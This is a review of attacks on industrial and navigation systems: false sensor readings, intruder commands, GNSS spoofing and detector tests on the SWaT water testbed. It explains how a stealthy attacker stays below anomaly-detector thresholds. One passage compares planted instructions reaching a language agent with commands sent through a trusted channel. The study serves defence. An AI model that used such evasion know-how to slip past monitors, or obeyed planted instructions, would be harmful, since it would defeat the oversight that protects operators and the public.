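The utility and the SBU both say there was an attack, and there seems little reason to doubt them. The evidence that false readings caused the outage is weaker, because it comes from an SBU investigation that the public knows mainly through Dragos. The evidence that FrostyGoop was involved is weaker still. Dragos found the malware in April 2024, at first judged with low confidence that somebody had built it for testing, and connected it to Lviv only after learning of the attack.

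### Three intrusions in Canada

Short official notices can make a changed setting sound like a false reading. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (October 2025) warned of three recent incidents. Attackers tampered with "water pressure values" at a water facility, which degraded service to the community. At an oil and gas company, they manipulated an automated tank gauge and triggered false alarms. On a farm, they manipulated the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo, and conditions could have become unsafe if nobody had caught the change in time.

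The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's later bulletin, *Non-state activity targeting Canadian operational technology*, uses information up to 23 January 2026. It does not describe any of these incidents as a case of false data, though any of them could be one and the tank gauge sounds like a textbook example. At the water system, the intruder manipulated the pressure valve controls, with minor effects. In the silo, the intruder changed the actual temperature and humidity, but there was no evidence of damage. The bulletin also mentions a fuel gauge at an airport, apparently the same tank gauge, where the intruder could view information but not manipulate any controls. It doesn't mention the false alarms.

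According to the later account, none of the three incidents clearly involved a false reading. The water and silo cases are closer to the attacks on Ukraine's power grid, in which intruders gave genuine commands. If someone changes a silo's target temperature and the silo overheats, its thermometer still shows the real temperature, so a farmer can see the problem on the screen. The farmer couldn't see it there if someone had falsified the thermometer reading instead.

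The false alarms could have come from false readings, or from true readings if someone had changed the limit that triggers the alarm. The bulletin lists alarms among the settings that such intruders change.

### The radiation spike at Chernobyl

The best example of readings that were almost certainly false comes from Chernobyl, although no controller acted on them. In the early hours of 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, 40 monitoring stations around the disused nuclear plant recorded a jump in radiation. The worst-affected stations recorded between 3 and 600 times the normal level. They then went offline, and those that came back a few days later gave normal readings. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Ukraine's nuclear regulator and much of the press attributed the jump to radioactive dust that the invading forces had stirred up.

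Control Global reports an analysis that rejects this explanation. The places, times and values of the readings don't match what dust or a leak from a facility would produce. The analysis also used data from a second monitoring network, which served the same purpose as the separately wired gauge on the water tank. It concludes with high confidence that radioactivity did not cause the spike, and more tentatively that someone may have manipulated the data. Physical evidence can show that a reading is false, but not whether someone forged it or the equipment failed, and the analysis names no culprit.

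### False satellite positions

An attacker can interfere with satellite navigation without touching the victim's equipment. A receiver on a ship or an aircraft works out its position from the timing of radio signals sent by satellites. In *spoofing*, someone transmits counterfeit signals, and the receiver correctly calculates a wrong position from them. *Jamming* drowns the real signals in noise, so the receiver can't calculate a position. A crew with a jammed receiver knows that something is wrong, whereas a spoofed position can look normal.

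Navigators have traditionally guarded against false positions by checking them against other instruments. The Royal Institute of Navigation, a British professional body, surveyed 300 captains and more than 100 experts and found that this is becoming harder. *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026) reproduces the institute's summary. It was published by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS. On modern ships, radar, radios, speed logs, clocks and satellite links all take data from the satellite navigation receiver, though many of them don't need it for their main purpose. One false signal can therefore affect several instruments at once, including some that a navigator would use as a check. RNTF sees a similar unnecessary dependence in aviation.

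The most frequently cited incident is the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025, near the Eliza Shoals west of Jeddah. Ships automatically broadcast their position so that others can avoid them, and tracking companies collect the broadcasts. The positions that *MSC Antonia* broadcast jumped about before it ran aground. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reported that they placed the ship some 80 km inland at one point. The day before the grounding, a British naval reporting centre received several reports of hours-long interference in the Red Sea, according to the shipping news site gCaptain.

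Tracking firms concluded from this that spoofing probably caused the accident. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* cites evidence of counterfeit signals from one of them, Pole Star Global, but notes that the ship's operator, MSC, has not publicly confirmed the cause. BIMCO, a large association of shipping companies, says only that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing.

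The caution is reasonable because the broadcasts are good evidence that the ship's receiver was getting false or disrupted signals, but they don't show what the officers on the bridge believed or did. No officer would steer by a position 80 km inland. A false position only a few hundred metres off is much more likely to put a ship on a shoal, and it would hardly stand out in the tracking data. The crew might have followed such an error, or they might have recognised the bad position, turned to other methods and made a mistake with those. An investigator would need the ship's own recordings and the officers' testimony to choose between these explanations.

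Other attributions are even less well supported. RNTF's *Governments Start Asking Shipping The Uncomfortable Questions On GNSS Spoofing* (2026) blames spoofing for the collision of the tankers *Adalynn* and *Front Eagle*, but does so in a picture caption.

### How often it happens

Spoofing is the only attack in this group with useful numbers. The Royal Institute of Navigation says that interference, including jamming, affects hundreds of vessels daily, and that mainstream media linked at least two collisions and groundings to interference in 2025. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on Georgia Tech research that covered 367,000 ships and identified 22 hot spots. None of these is an official count, but governments are treating the problem as routine. In October 2026, Britain's maritime safety agency advised the sector to plan for disruption and practise navigating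 without GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

These numbers come from the positions that ships broadcast publicly, so anyone with a receiver can see when a tanker's reported track crosses a desert. However, this method detects crude attacks more readily than subtle ones. gCaptain quotes figures from the tracking firm Windward showing that the average jump in reported position grew from 600 km in late 2024 to 6,300 km in early 2025. This is weak evidence that the danger grew tenfold, since a crew can spot a 600 km error as easily as a 6,300 km one.

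Factories don't broadcast their tank levels, so there is no similar data for counting attacks on industrial plants. Case reports can establish that an attack took place and often how it worked. They can't show how common attacks are, because nobody knows how many plants intruders have entered, or how many breakdowns engineers blamed on worn parts had another cause.

Stuxnet shows how easily an attack can go unrecognized. Someone submitted a sample of its pressure attack to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Security researchers took notice in 2010 only because the makers had taken much less care to hide a later version. That version still contained the pressure attack in disabled form, and Langner thinks the earlier malware might otherwise never have been discovered. In Lviv, the intruders may have entered the network in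 April 2023, nine months before the heating failed.

Ordinary sensor faults make attacks harder to detect, because where many sensors are already faulty, one more wrong reading wouldn't make anyone suspect an attack. Control Global describes a large industrial site where engineers compared the sensors' raw electrical signals with the readings on the operators' screens. More than half of the sensors were dead or out of calibration, and the control-room software had identified none of these faults.

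## Industrial incidents involving genuine commands, and incident counts

An intruder who can send genuine commands to a plant's equipment has little need for false readings. In several of the best-known attacks on industry, the equipment carried out an order sent in the normal format over the normal channel. In others, the intruder rewrote or destroyed the equipment's software.

Commands sent by an intruder are an awkward case for the test of whether a system did what it was designed to do. A substation circuit breaker is designed to open when the control centre sends the command. If an intruder takes over a control-centre computer and sends that command, the breaker opens as designed. Nobody has tampered with the breaker or given it false information about the world. The only thing wrong is who sent the command, and it was the intruder who decided to cut the power. In Lviv, by contrast,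 the harmful decision came from the heating system's own rule, if Dragos's account is right.

The equivalent attack on a language agent is to log in with the user's stolen password and ask for a payment. The agent would be obeying the channel it is supposed to obey, so a defence that separates instructions from information would not help. Such a defence could in principle stop a planted instruction, which arrives through a channel that should carry only information.

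### Maroochy Shire, 2000

The sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, had 142 pumping stations that received commands by radio. Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation of the control system for a contractor, resigned in December 1999, and the council then turned him down for a job. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that he drove around the area at least 46 times between 28 February and 23 April 2000, sending commands with stolen radio equipment. Pumps didn't run when they should have, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

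The stations and the central computer accepted messages from anything that gave a valid station number. An investigator from the contractor used this to expose the intruder. Corrupting messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, but he visited the station and found it working properly. He renumbered the real station as 3, so any further message from number 14 had to be bogus. The intruder switched to another number and continued.

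Staff had first blamed the installation, but the stations' settings kept changing after they reinstalled the software. Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022) adds that the system kept no logs until early February, so engineers could see little of what was happening. On 16 March they confirmed that a person was causing the faults, but the attack continued. The central computer could no longer control the network properly, and the council sent workers out to run pumps by hand. The big overflow came ten days after the confirmation. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident, and the contractor spent more than A$500,000.

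Even at the trial, it was hard to tell the attack from ordinary malfunctions. Boden argued that system faults or staff errors could have produced some of the messages, and he pointed to identical ones from numbers the prosecution didn't attribute to him. Engineers testified that those came from people trying to repair the damage. The court convicted him in October 2001 and sentenced him to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss report evidence that the problems associated with the attack stopped when the police arrested him, but Idaho National Laboratory says faults didn't return to their normal level until October 2000. Both could be true if settings he had changed kept causing faults after his arrest.

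The pumping stations handled the messages they received as designed, so the case passes the test. Much of it is outside the subject, though, because changing a station's settings is like turning the thermostat's dial rather than putting ice on its sensor. Boden did some of both. He sent false data as well as instructions, and he suppressed alarms, so the operators were also misinformed.

### The Ukrainian grid, 2015 and 2016

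On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies within about half an hour. An American government team later interviewed the companies' staff and concluded that several people had operated the breakers remotely, through the companies' own control software or ordinary remote-access tools. At one company, employees watched a cursor move by itself and open breakers.

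The intruders then made recovery harder by erasing computers and corrupting the firmware of devices that connected the control centres to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within hours. Two months later, the companies were still running with reduced control.

The breakers carried out valid commands, and the attackers didn't need to deceive the operators, who could see what was happening but couldn't prevent it. This is the clearest case of a plant carrying out commands from an unauthorized person. The firmware damage is simpler still, because a device with corrupted firmware doesn't follow its rule at all.

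The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a single transmission substation north of Kyiv and cut off roughly a fifth of the capital's power for a little over an hour. Staff again restored power by hand. This time the commands came from malware, which the security company ESET named Industroyer. ESET found that it could use several of the protocols that grid equipment uses, so it could command the breakers without exploiting a flaw in them or needing a person to operate the controls.

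One component of Industroyer may have been closer to environment manipulation. It was meant to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous, but it didn't work. Dragos argued in 2019 that the intruders expected engineers to restore power by hand, as they had the year before, and wanted them to do so without knowing that the grid had lost its protection. If so, the plan depended on the engineers following a sound procedure in an environment the intruders had secretly changed. Dragos inferred this intention from code that failed, and the blackout itself involved only genuine commands.

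### Triton, 2017

Triton is malware that targeted a safety instrumented system, a plant's separate shutdown controller. Intruders used it at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017) quotes the original account by the security firm FireEye, in which the attacker gained remote access to an engineer's workstation and used it to reprogram the safety controllers.

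The attack was discovered because the safety controllers failed a self-check. A controller of this type has redundant processors that run the same program, so that one can fail without disabling the protection, and they regularly check that their copies match. On the evening of 4 August 2017, the copies failed this check. A controller in that condition can't be relied on to act in an emergency, so its designers had made it stop the process, which was the safest action available. Six controllers started a shutdown and the refinery stood idle for ten days, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022).

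The same thing had happened on a smaller scale two months earlier, on 2 June, when the intruders accidentally shut down one safety controller and halted the refinery for a week. The automatic check worked that time too, but engineers from the manufacturer attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network.

Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue from the August shutdown at about $938,000, which looks very low for ten days without production at a large refinery. The attack did no physical damage. Dragos thought it could have caused major damage and deaths, but this would have required more than Triton, because a disabled safety system hurts nobody until the process becomes dangerous. A commentary from SANS, a security training organisation, therefore argues that Triton was a "supporting attack", meant to accompany a second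 one that would make the process unsafe. It raises the question of where that second attack was, and suggests that the refinery may only have been a testing ground.

Triton is outside the subject of this report because the intruders replaced part of the controllers' logic. The only rule that worked as designed was the self-check, and it caused the only known loss, ten idle days. That was the right outcome, since finding out that the safety system couldn't be trusted was worth the downtime.

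### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, intruders attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. At the farms, the intruders damaged firmware and deleted files on the equipment that connects each site to the grid. The grid operator lost its connection to the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, the intruders tried to run software that erases data, but the plant's security software blocked it.

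CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, first disclosed another victim, a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. Its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at around 7 a.m. on 29 December. Staff found that someone had put the PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password. They reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups while the intruder was still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The intruder's activity continued until about 10:10 a.m.

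Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so its managers assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated for more than three months. If the turbine had stopped in a different week, the event might still be recorded as a contractor's mistake. Resetting the controllers had erased their logs, and the intruder had wrecked the device used to get in. The investigators eventually traced the intruder's route back to one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote equipment.

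The identity of the attackers is disputed. CERT Polska found that the infrastructure used in the attacks largely matched that of the group Static Tundra. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* links this group to Russia's FSB, but notes that other firms suspect Sandworm, the Russian group that Western governments blame for the Ukrainian blackouts. CERT Polska's head told the Associated Press, in an interview published by SecurityWeek, that "the motivation was just destruction". He said he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country.

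Neither report describes a false reading. The damaged devices at the farms had stopped following any rule. The incident at the smaller heat plant more closely resembles the 2015 incident in Ukraine, because the controller was working properly when it obeyed the stop command, and the password then kept its owners from restarting it.

### How many attacks involve false readings

In the *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) list 57 attacks in 2025 that had physical consequences, down 25% from 76 in 2024. OT, or operational technology, is the industry's name for computers that run physical equipment. They count only deliberate, publicly reported attacks on industry, transport and infrastructure that they are highly confident are genuine. A production delay counts as a physical consequence.

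Most of the 57 incidents have little to do with how a controller makes decisions. In a typical case, criminals encrypt a company's office computers and demand a ransom, and the factory stops because it can't process orders or because managers shut it as a precaution. The most expensive attack of the year stopped Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for over a month and cost the British economy an estimated $2.5 billion.

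The claim that most of the attacks were ransomware is partly a guess. The report's appendix labels 24 of the 57 as ransomware, 11 as the work of hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) and 3 as the work of states. Ginter and colleagues assume that most of the other 19, which have no known culprit, were also ransomware, because hacktivists usually boast about their attacks and state attacks are rare. That is reasonable, but ransomware has a majority only if it accounts for at least five of those 19.

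Only one entry in the appendix, the grounding of *MSC Antonia*, clearly alleges a false reading. The ship's operator hasn't confirmed the cause, and Ginter and colleagues are more certain than the evidence allows. They blame jamming in one passage and spoofing in another, although the two would affect a crew quite differently. According to the appendix, spoofed data confused the ship's position broadcasts, but that doesn't explain the grounding.

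Another entry is harder to classify. In January 2025, a 15-year-old got into a system that sets routes for ships in the Mediterranean and changed some of the routes, and several ships, including oil tankers, went off course. The crews apparently followed the changed routes as they normally would. The change was a genuine command from the wrong person if crews treat a route as an order, but false information if they treat it as a description of where they are supposed to go. The same ambiguity comes up with language agents, which often read text that is partly instruction and partly information.

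In three entries, intruders manipulated a process directly, apparently through controls that were reachable from the internet:

- At a dam in Norway, the flow of water was 497 litres a second above normal for four hours, in a river that can carry 20,000.
- At a small hydroelectric plant in Tczew, Poland, changed settings stopped the turbine.
- At a Canadian water utility, the intruder tampered with the water pressure, which degraded service to the community.

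That makes five of the 57 cases, one or two of which involved false information. The true number could be higher, because 65% of the public reports didn't give enough detail to show how the attack had affected operations. For example, according to one entry, an American cyberattack kept Iran from launching missiles at American warplanes, but almost nothing is public about how the attack worked.

Dale Peterson, an industrial security consultant, concludes that the number of such incidents was very small in 2025 and had hardly changed since 2022. He attributes most of the fall since 2024 to a decline in ransomware, which by his count dropped from 45 cases to 23 (one fewer than the appendix labels). He criticizes the report's statement that attacks by states and hacktivists doubled. The total rose from 7 to 14, but state attacks fell from 6 to 3 while hacktivist attacks rose from 1 to 11. Peterson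 says percentages aren't useful with numbers this small. The five cases above are also too few to show a trend.

The report also has a commercial interest. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells hardware that restricts data flow into industrial networks, and the report recommends such hardware. Hale and Walhof come from ICS STRIVE, a database of incidents. A company that sells such hardware gains from alarming numbers, so the report deserves credit for leading with a decline, as Peterson acknowledges. The report also publishes every entry, so readers can check the work, which contains errors. For example, the appendix puts Jaguar Land Rover's direct losses at $900 billion, while the main text gives direct recovery costs of $258 million.

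Ginter and colleagues say their total is certainly too low. Ginter, in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, suggests that companies have become warier of disclosing details that could later get them sued. But Ginter and colleagues also argue that not many serious attacks remain hidden, and their arguments for this are weaker than their count. One relies on a survey in which about ten of 330 respondents had suffered an outage or a degraded engineering system after a security incident. They treat ten as a small number, but it is 3% of the respondents. The world has many thousands of industrial sites, so even a much lower rate would produce far more than 57 cases a year. The survey also counted accidents and minor problems, and its respondents may not be typical, so it can't establish a large hidden total either.

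Their better argument is that people notice when the lights go out or a factory closes. This is true of blackouts and ransomware, but not of an attack like the one on Natanz, which seems to have been designed to make the damage look like ordinary wear. More recently, the public didn't notice when a turbine stopped at the smaller Polish heat plant. That stoppage appears to meet the report's criteria, but the report came out in March 2026, five months before CERT Polska disclosed the incident. It classed the whole Polish attack as a "near miss" and didn't count it.

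### What the attackers altered

False readings are rare in these records, and when intruders did falsify readings in a plant, they usually changed something else as well. A likely reason is that an intruder who can falsify a measurement can often send a command instead, which takes less knowledge of the process. Ginter and colleagues expect even states to use the cheapest method that works. The small number of cases is therefore poor evidence that false readings don't work. At Taum Sauk and Buncefield, false readings led to serious damage without any attacker.

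None of the industrial cases closely matches the example of the open hallway window, where the sensor reads correctly. Satellite spoofing is the closest, because it changes the radio signals around a ship rather than the ship's receiver.

The last column of the table separates harm that an intruder ordered directly from harm that came out of the plant's own rules.

| Case | Readings | Commands or settings | Logic or firmware | The world itself | Source of the harmful action |
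|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Yes, false messages and missing alarms | Yes | No | No | Mostly the intruder's commands |
| Stuxnet, pressure attack | Yes | Probably, sensor calibration | Yes | No | Malicious code, probably helped by relief controllers following their own rule |
| Stuxnet, speed attack | Frozen display | No | Yes | No | Malicious code |
| Ukraine, 2015 | None reported | Yes | Yes, to delay recovery | No | Intruders' commands |
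| Ukraine, 2016 | None reported | Yes | No | Tried to remove protection | Malware's commands |
| Triton, 2017 | None reported | No | Yes | No | Safety controllers' own rule, which caused only a shutdown |
| Chernobyl monitors, 2022 | Almost certainly false, cause unknown | No | No | No | None |
| Lviv heating, 2024 | Yes, according to Dragos | No | Yes, older firmware | No | Probably the heating system's own rule |
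| Mediterranean ship routes, 2025 | No | Yes, if a route is an order | No | No | Crews following altered routes |
| *MSC Antonia*, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes, radio signals | Unconfirmed, possibly the crew relying on a false position |
| Norwegian dam and Tczew, 2025 | None reported | Yes | No | No | Intruders' commands |
| Canadian water utility and silo, 2025 | None confirmed | Yes | No | No | Intruders' commands |
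| Canadian tank gauge, 2025 | Possibly | Possibly | No | No | Unclear, false alarms only |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | None reported | Yes, to delay recovery | Yes | No | Damaged equipment |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | None reported | Yes | No, apart from the device used to get in | No | Intruder's stop commands |

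## Experiments on physical testbeds and power-grid models

Investigators of real attacks often have little data, as at Maroochy and the smaller Polish heat plant, where logs were missing. Even with good records, nobody can rerun an attack to see whether a better detector would have caught it. Researchers therefore build small plants, or simulate large ones, and attack them while recording every signal, so they know which readings were false and when.

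### The SWaT water plant

The best-known of these plants is the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It fills a room and turns raw water into drinking water in six stages, each with its own PLC. The stages include chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis. In December 2015, researchers ran the plant normally for seven days and then launched attacks during the next four. According to *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), they recorded 24 sensors and the states of 27 pumps, valves and other actuators every second. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) says the resulting dataset is probably the most used in its field.

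Several of the attacks tried to overflow or drain tanks, and others tried to break pipes or stop filtration (*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, 2025). The attackers either sent the PLCs false readings, causing them to issue wrong commands, or overrode the PLCs' commands. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) notes that the attackers usually didn't hide the effects. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) counts 26 attacks that changed a single point in a single stage. Few of the attacks therefore resemble the carefully matched false readings in the power-grid theorem.

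Some papers list 36 attacks and others 41, probably because five had no physical impact, according to *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019).

### Detector scores on the SWaT recordings

Most detectors learn the usual pattern of the plant's signals from the normal days, then flag departures from it on the attack days. Researchers commonly report an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of attack time that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

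Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared eleven detectors, which scored from 0.73 to 0.88 and missed between 14% and 42% of the attack samples. Other recent scores are higher. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists five models between 0.926 and 0.975, and *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports about 0.98 for a small model that uses only ten of the 51 signals.

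These numbers are a poor guide to performance in a working plant, partly because a single attack dominates the recordings. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) divides the attacks into 35 stretches, one of which is a ten-hour disruption of filtration. Together they last about 15 hours. A detector that flagged the ten-hour attack perfectly and missed the other 34 would therefore score about 0.79, better than four of the eleven detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested.

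Some researchers also use "point adjustment", which credits a detector with a whole attack if it flags any moment of it. One alarm may be enough to alert an operator, but even a detector that raised alarms at random would almost certainly hit a ten-hour attack at least once. *PhaseNet++* (2026) reports unadjusted scores to give a fairer picture of what the model can distinguish. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial detectors, points out that nobody repeated any of the SWaT attacks, and calls the data "nearly useless" for judging whether a detector can catch one class of attack.

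False alarms are a more serious problem. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set the alarm thresholds of five detectors so that each would flag 1% of the normal training data. On the later recordings, four of them flagged 78 to 80% of normal operating time. The fifth, which derives explicit rules about the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. An F1 score can hide this failure because researchers often use labelled attacks to choose the threshold, as Ozbek and colleagues did, and a plant that has never knowingly been attacked has no such data.

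Shi and colleagues don't identify the physical cause of the change. It may be partly due to the plant's slow recovery after each attack, which the labels count as normal. Plants also change for ordinary reasons, such as new settings or worn equipment, so one remedy is to keep updating the detector's model of normal operation. This cut one detector's false alarms to 1.3% of normal time, but the detector then caught only 35% of the attack time. Updating can also make a detector treat a long attack as normal, and Shi and colleagues found signs of this with the ten-hour attack.

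Good results on SWaT don't necessarily carry over to other plants. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, finds that detectors score consistently lower on WADI, a water-distribution testbed. In Shi and colleagues' tests, two detectors that ranked attack moments above normal ones more than 80% of the time on SWaT did so only about 45% of the time on WADI, slightly worse than chance. Updating the baseline recovered much of the loss.

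Ozbek and colleagues also tested detectors whose supposedly normal training data contained some attacks. Adding attack samples equal to 1% of the data cut the best detector's score from 0.88 to 0.44, while the scores of some simpler methods hardly changed. A real plant could easily have this problem, because an unnoticed attack would be in its archives as normal operation.

### How much damage a hidden attacker can do

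A detection rate depends heavily on which attacks the researchers try. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues showed this on SWaT in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). In one stage of the plant, a PLC controls the water's acidity. It starts a hydrochloric acid pump when the pH sensor reads above 7.05 and stops it when the reading falls below 6.95. The researchers sent the PLC a falsely high pH, so it kept adding acid. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes.

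Their detector caught this attack and all the random ones they tried, but they didn't take this as evidence of security, because an attacker who knew the detector's model and threshold could stay just under the threshold and would adjust if the defender lowered it. The detection rate against such an attacker is always zero, however good the detector is.

They therefore proposed measuring instead how far an attacker can push the process in a given time without raising an alarm. They plot this against the average time between false alarms, because any detector can limit the attacker if it is allowed to go off constantly. They prefer this time to a false-alarm percentage, which can mislead because even a 0.1% rate would mean about 86 false alarms a day for a detector that made one decision a second.

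The measure lets them compare two ways of using the residual, the gap between a reading and the model's prediction. A *stateless* test looks at each residual separately. A *stateful* test keeps a running total, which in their version follows the rule

*S* ← max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *δ*)

where *r* is the latest residual and *δ* is a small allowance for ordinary error. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold.

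In an example with invented numbers, a detector predicts a tank's level each minute from the previous reading. If it uses a stateless test with a 5 mm threshold, an attacker can report a level just under 5 mm below the prediction every minute. Each prediction starts from the last false reading, so the errors add up, and after an hour the real level is about 300 mm above the reported one. With a stateful test that has an allowance of 1 mm a minute and an alarm threshold of 10 mm, the attacker can add 10 mm of error at once but only 1 mm a minute after that, so reaching 300 mm takes nearly five hours.

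The real tank in SWaT has the same margin. Its PLC closes the inlet when the water-level reading reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so the attacker has to make the sensor read 0.3 m too low to cause an overflow. Urbina and colleagues calculated the effect of 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. The stateful test prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

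Acidity was harder to protect because its physics is harder to model. With the best model, the attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5, compared with less than three minutes with the others. No model could prevent the drop indefinitely. The delay helps only if a person or another device can intervene in that time.

Urbina and colleagues repeated the comparison in two other settings. One was a working American water facility with more than 100 controllers, where they recorded over 200 GB of network traffic. They couldn't attack the facility, so they calculated how large a false reading would have gone unnoticed. The other was a simulation of the equipment that keeps a power grid's frequency at 60 Hz. They could attack the simulation, but it didn't produce realistic false alarms. The stateful test did better in all three settings, except in the simulation at thresholds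 so low that false alarms came every few seconds. Yet most of the earlier papers they surveyed had used stateless tests.

The simulation also showed that a controller that took account of accumulated past errors gradually brought the frequency back to 60 Hz when the attacker interfered with the equipment that carries out the controller's commands. It gave no such long-term protection against false readings, because it was correcting towards the wrong value.

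### Sensors the attacker doesn't know about

A reading that the attacker can't alter limits the damage further. At the water facility, Urbina and colleagues found pairs of signals that normally rose and fell together. A model that used both signals in a pair constrained the attacker more than a model of one signal did, provided the attacker had falsified only one of the two.

Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues (2020), in *The More the Merrier*, extended the idea by adding "hidden" sensors, which take measurements the plant doesn't need for control. An intruder watching the control traffic wouldn't see these sensors, because they don't have to transmit until the detector requests a reading. The researchers connected a real PLC to a simulated chemical plant whose reactor normally runs at a pressure of about 2,800 kPa and shuts down at 3,000 kPa.

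An attacker who falsified the reactor's pressure reading could drive the real pressure to the shutdown limit without setting off that sensor's own alarm. Also monitoring the pressure in a separator, another vessel in the same process, exposed the attack quickly because the two pressures normally move together. A third sensor, unrelated to the reactor pressure, gave no useful protection. After detection, the controller could replace the false reading with an estimate based on a hidden sensor's reading of another vessel's pressure, and the plant kept running close to normal.

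Even an attacker who knew about the separator sensor and adapted to it could move the reactor pressure only slightly. Giraldo and colleagues add that access to both sensors wouldn't allow serious damage either, but the attack in their plot falsifies only the reactor pressure reading. An attacker with full control of both readings could presumably make them agree, as in the water-tank example.

### Access, operators and years of false alarms

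Researchers who attack a testbed start with access that a real intruder would have to gain. Urbina and colleagues connected their own device to SWaT's internal network, which doesn't check who sent a message, and gave their attacker complete knowledge of the detector. These are sensible assumptions for finding the worst case, but the experiment can't show how often a real attacker would have that access and knowledge. The testbed also limited which attacks they could run, since rapidly switching the pumps on and off would have damaged the equipment.

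These experiments measure whether an alarm goes off but not how people respond to it. The human response has often been the weak point in real incidents, as when engineers at the Saudi refinery blamed the first Triton shutdown on a mechanical fault. An operator who has seen many false alarms may dismiss a real one even faster. Urbina and colleagues list the response to alarms as one of the biggest open problems, because an automatic response to a false alarm could make a plant unsafe.

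The testbeds also run too briefly to show how much of a burden false alarms would be. At the rate Urbina and colleagues consider tolerable, one every 170 minutes, a single tank would produce about eight false alarms a day, or 3,000 a year. That rate is based on only eight hours of normal operation, and therefore on about three false alarms. Eight hours is also too short to include a change of season, a replaced pump or a sensor slowly drifting out of calibration.

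### Household devices and the power grid

An attacker can also change the physical conditions that sensors measure, without falsifying any readings. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated such an attack on power grids. The attacker takes over internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switches them on at the same time. The attacker does not tamper with the grid's own instruments and controllers, which correctly measure a real jump in demand.

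The danger comes from the grid's own protective rules. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, protective relays disconnect the generators to save them from damage, which makes the shortage worse. Relays also disconnect overloaded lines, which moves the power to other lines and may overload them.

In a model of the Polish grid in summer 2008, Soltan and colleagues found that a 1% rise in demand set off a chain of 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand. Raising demand by 1% would take about 210,000 air conditioners. To study sudden changes in frequency, they used a much smaller model with nine connection points, because they knew of no large one available to academics. In that model, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator.

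In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) responded to the earlier simulations by modeling a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. They included protections that those simulations had left out or simplified, and found no blackout even when demand rose by 30%, which would take about 24 million air conditioners.

| Sudden change in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
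|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | Polish grid, 2008: 263 lines fail, 86% of demand cut off. Polish grid, 2004: one line fails, no outage | Frequency dips to about 59.9 Hz, no protection acts |
| 10% rise | Polish grid, 2004: 11 lines fail, 46% of demand cut off | Grid cuts off 5% of demand and stabilises |
| 30% rise | Nine-point model: all generators disconnect | Grid cuts off up to 25% of demand in some areas, and regions drift to different frequencies |
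| Fall | Nine-point model, 20%: all generators disconnect | 30%: a quarter of generation disconnects, frequency returns close to 60 Hz |

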